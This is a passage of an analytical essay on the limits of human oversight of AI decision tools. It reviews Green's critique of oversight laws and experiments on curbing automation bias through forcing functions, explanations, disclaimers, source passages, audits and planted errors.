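Most of these laws assume that a competent person with enough authority can catch a tool's mistakes. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that, on the available evidence, people cannot do what the policies expect. In his view, the policies therefore make faulty or controversial tools look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility by pointing to the human overseer.

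Green proposed moving the main safeguard from the individual official to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

Much of the experimental evidence since then supports him. The radiologists who accepted false mammogram categories had the training and authority that the EU's guidance requires. The British rules also show how oversight can make a decision look acceptable. If an official's involvement counts as meaningful, the claimant loses their special rights, whether or not the official would notice an error.

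One reply is that catching errors is only part of a human's job. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price list other roles, such as giving reasons for a decision, treating the affected person with dignity and being accountable for the result. An official who catches few errors might still do all three, but the official in the test case does badly in these roles too, since she cannot tell the claimant why the diary made no difference. Crootof, Kaminski and Price also criticise lawmakers who simply add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses, and argue that the law should regulate the person and the machine as one system.

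Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable but thinks institutions can account for this. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he separates cases in which a decision cannot be made without a human from those in which a human only corrects the system. He borrows from democratic theory, which has long dealt with how to give people power without simply trusting them to use it well. His approach develops Green's argument more than it rebuts it.

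Green's conclusion may also be too broad, because oversight rules require different things of reviewers. No one can tell that a fluent summary omits a diary without seeing the file, but before summaries were available, officials routinely read the file. A rule like California's, which requires the reviewer to examine relevant information besides the output, relies on the more ordinary ability to read a file. It can still fail if managers allow ten minutes for a sixty-page file, or if the official has already made up her mind.

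Green's demand for evidence is harder to meet. The Home Office's pilot could not provide any because specialists had removed the faulty summaries. A trial on closed cases could, if it kept some of the faulty summaries in.

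## What reduces over-reliance?

Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they adopt a tool. Most of the relevant experiments change what people see on the screen, or when they see it, and count how many of the tool's wrong answers they still accept. Several changes lower that number. But anything that makes people warier will lower it, so the number of right answers they stop accepting also matters.

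### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking people to write down their own answer before they see the AI's advice gives them something to compare it with. This is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts a person's first reaction so that they think before going on. Doctors used cognitive forcing functions before AI, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI system suggested a swap and explained it, but identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In the first design, people chose before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion,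 and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Comparison groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately.

When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people in the comparison groups followed it 64 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. People with a forcing design followed it 48 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time. People without any AI found the right ingredient in 49 per cent of the same meals, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first to waiting.

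Over all the meals, forcing made almost no difference (57 per cent right, compared with 56 for the comparison groups). The forcing groups did much better on the meals with bad advice, so they presumably did worse on those with good advice. By a rough calculation, they got 67 per cent of those right, compared with 72 for the comparison groups. They also rated the system as more complex. Forcing helped most among people who enjoy mental effort. With wrong advice, their share of fully correct swaps rose from 2 to 11 per cent, while everyone else's rose from 3 to 6, which could be chance.

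Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 70 American doctors did better if they saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own answer, using the same written cases as Goh and colleagues. Doctors with only ordinary reference sources scored 75 per cent, those who answered first scored 82, and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 per cent better than those who answered first on the final diagnosis and next steps.

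The trial provides little evidence about resisting bad advice, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI alone scored at least 87 per cent. It does show that deciding first can hurt performance when the tool is usually better than the person. Doctors who answered first also pasted their answers into the tool, and Everett and colleagues saw signs that its output was then biased towards those answers, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. A purchasing manager who decides first should probably keep her choice out of the prompt.

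Research tools that show a plan can also interrupt the user at that point. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI plan and draft. Three of the tasks contained a planted error. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group accepted faulty drafts least often and the what-if group most often, but neither differed measurably from the group with no questions. Users thought the what-if questions were more helpful than the assumptions questions.

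In the raw data, the assumptions group reached a correct verdict more often than the group that had no questions. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, its odds of a correct verdict were less than half those of the other group. People also did worse on drafts with errors in the raw data but better in the adjusted analysis, so the outcome may be coded the wrong way round in that analysis. Even if it is, the experiment is weak support for adding such questions.

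### Explanations

Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations alone can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. The explanations also made people rate the answers more highly and ask fewer follow-up questions. An explanation should help a person spot faulty reasoning, but Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often take its mere presence as a sign of competence and don't evaluate what it says.

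Explanations help if they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task. If a tool rates supplier B safest because it has had one recall and supplier A three, the manager can look up the recalls. If the reason given is that supplier B has a strong safety culture, she would have to do the research she was using the tool to avoid.

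### Expressed doubt, sources and inconsistencies

A tool can also express uncertainty in its answers. Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this with a search engine that answered medical questions, hedging some wrong answers either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that first-person hedges lower users' trust and make users' own answers more accurate. Because hedging every answer gives only a general warning, hedges must appear more often on wrong answers to help people tell them from right ones.

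Ratings from other models can also lead people to doubt an AI's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half.

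This is one of the more encouraging results, because the warning varied from case to case and the outcome measured was the quality of the doctors' reasoning. The abstract gives only the combined score, so the doctors could have done worse on the three cases with good advice despite the overall gain. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to catch than natural ones. Models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, and a mistake shared by all three raters would get a green light.

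In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues went on to test how sources and inconsistencies affect reliance. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones. Few other remedies do both. Kim and colleagues add that junk sources or broken links would presumably not help. That caution seems justified, since invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones in Li and Aral's experiment.

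People also relied less on wrong answers when they noticed an inconsistency, such as an explanation that contradicted itself. A tool could make inconsistencies easier to notice by running a request twice and marking where the two reports conflict. That would take twice as much computing, and it would miss any error that appears in both.

### Disclaimers, highlighted words and implicit answers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three remedies in a randomised trial with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, with a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common.

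One group saw the plain advice. A second saw it with a reminder to verify the information. A third saw it with highlights on words the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth got an implicit answer, which was either an argument that supported one option without naming it or a calculation without the last step. The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the law school questions when it differed from their first answer.

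| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 21 |

All three remedies reduced over-reliance here. Highlighting and implicit answers also seem to have made people less likely to follow good advice, although those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer measurably improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed. That result is fragile, because it was the only one of 12 such comparisons to reach statistical significance, and only narrowly (p = 0.04). The groups' final accuracy did not differ measurably.

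No remedy improved that ratio in the jar task. With plain advice, people moved at least slightly towards better estimates 91 per cent of the time and towards worse ones 85 per cent of the time. With implicit answers, those figures fell to 67 and 57 per cent. Relative to the time they took on their first answer, people given implicit answers also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people given plain advice. Some may have decided the missing sum was not worth doing.

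Confidence was also a poor guide to whether people had used the advice well. On the law school questions, it rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they made the right choice.

Conditions in the trial probably favored disclaimers. Participants saw the reminder four times, whereas an office worker might see it forty times a day, and Bo and colleagues warn that people learn to ignore constant alerts. Participants had also just answered each question themselves, which is itself a forcing function. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study of medical students in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much diagnostic advice they took.

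More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite research by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. An official who reads "this tool often skips handwritten pages" knows to look for a handwritten diary, which she wouldn't know from reading "AI can make mistakes". But someone has to find out where the tool fails before they can write such a warning.

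### Source passages or a model's explanation

Irons and colleagues tested which material, shown beside an AI answer, helps people check it. They asked 162 people to judge 15 AI answers to questions about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it recommended. On average, 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw a language model's explanation.

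People took an average of 45.8 seconds to reach a correct judgement with the article, 33.0 with the passages and 25.4 with the explanation. Their overall accuracy was 85.7, 83.1 and 80.8 per cent respectively, differences that could be due to chance. Ideally, they would have accepted about 70 per cent of the answers. They accepted 71.5 per cent with the article, 64.7 with the passages and 86.5 with the explanation.

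The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes disputed the answer anyway. A more neutral explanation, or one that argued both sides, might work better. But people make much the same request in practice, such as when a manager asks a chatbot to explain why its answer is right.

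Accuracy was similar in all three groups for short facts, such as a location, but for lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with the explanation. A reader may be able to confirm the date on supplier B's safety certificate from three paragraphs, but cannot tell from them whether a list of its accidents is complete.

### Wrong answers avoided and right answers lost

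Overall accuracy does not show most of what happened in this experiment. Combining the accuracy and acceptance figures with the fact that 30 in 100 answers were wrong gives approximate numbers for each kind of judgement.

| Per 100 answers (70 right, 30 wrong) | Full article | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 64 | 59 | 69 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 11 | 1 |
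| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 22 | 24 | 12 |
| Minutes needed | 76 | 55 | 42 |

When people see passages instead of the explanation, they accept 12 fewer wrong answers but reject 10 more right ones, which is a small improvement if the two mistakes are equally bad. With the full article, they make fewer mistakes in total than with the passages, but take 21 minutes longer.

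The passages are harder to justify when the tool is more accurate. Suppose only 5 of the 100 answers are wrong, and people accept the same shares of right and wrong answers as before. They would accept 3 wrong answers and reject 2 right ones with the explanation, compared with 1 and 15 with the passages. The passages would prevent people from accepting 2 wrong answers but lead them to reject 13 more right ones, so they are worth using only if accepting a wrong answer does six or seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A remedy that looks good in an experiment with many errors can therefore make decisions worse in an office where errors are rare. People may reject fewer answers when the tool is better, but the experiment didn't test that.

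The harm from rejecting an AI tool's correct answer depends on what the person does next. An official who distrusts an accurate summary of a claim and reads the file instead loses some time without harming the claimant. A doctor who dismisses a correct diagnosis and acts on her own may harm the patient. Remedies that make people warier of AI advice are therefore safest where a reliable fallback exists.

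### What an organisation can change

An employer can also change what it asks of its staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. The experiments above provide only indirect evidence about organisational measures, so the case for most of these measures relies on inference from related results.

One proposal is to require reasons for accepting advice as well as for rejecting it. Officials in the Spanish prison and police systems have to justify an override in writing, which makes agreement the easier choice. If the official in the arthritis case had to write down which evidence supported her refusal, she might notice that she could cite only the summary. Buçinca's experiment did not test written reasons, and none of its three designs asked people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong,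 although Ghosh and colleagues cite it as showing that doing so reduces over-reliance. The proposal's likely weakness is that officials would write stock phrases, which a language model can supply in seconds. Giving reasons would also take about 33 hours for 1,000 claims, at two minutes each.

Sampled audits are easier to justify. They would check a random selection of outputs in the way the Home Office pilot checked every summary. If 9 per cent of summaries are faulty, a random sample of just 50 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one faulty summary (1 − 0.91⁵⁰). An audit after the decision cannot prevent the mistake, although the office can reopen the case. Audits are mainly useful for showing how often the tool fails and on what, which is the information needed to write a specific warning.

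An employer could also plant errors, as researchers do, to see whether staff catch them. This might give staff a reason to look, and it would make errors less rare and so perhaps easier to catch. In the nearest test, by Shaw and Nave, payment and immediate feedback led people to override more planted errors, but the study does not show whether they would have stayed alert a month later. Closed cases are the safest place to try this, because a planted error in a live case could reach a claimant. The results would be a more reliable measure of a team than of one official. If an official catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 per cent.

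None of these measures works unless people have time to check. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people given a 30-second deadline followed wrong answers about as often as right ones. Setting aside time for checking would use up some of the time the tool saves, but not necessarily all of it. In the Home Office pilot, summaries saved 23 minutes per transcript. If officials also read the full transcript in one case out of five, at about 72 minutes each, this would add an average of about 14 minutes per case, leaving a saving of about 9 minutes. The office should choose those cases at random, because officials choosing for themselves might never pick a claim whose summary had left out the claimant's diary.
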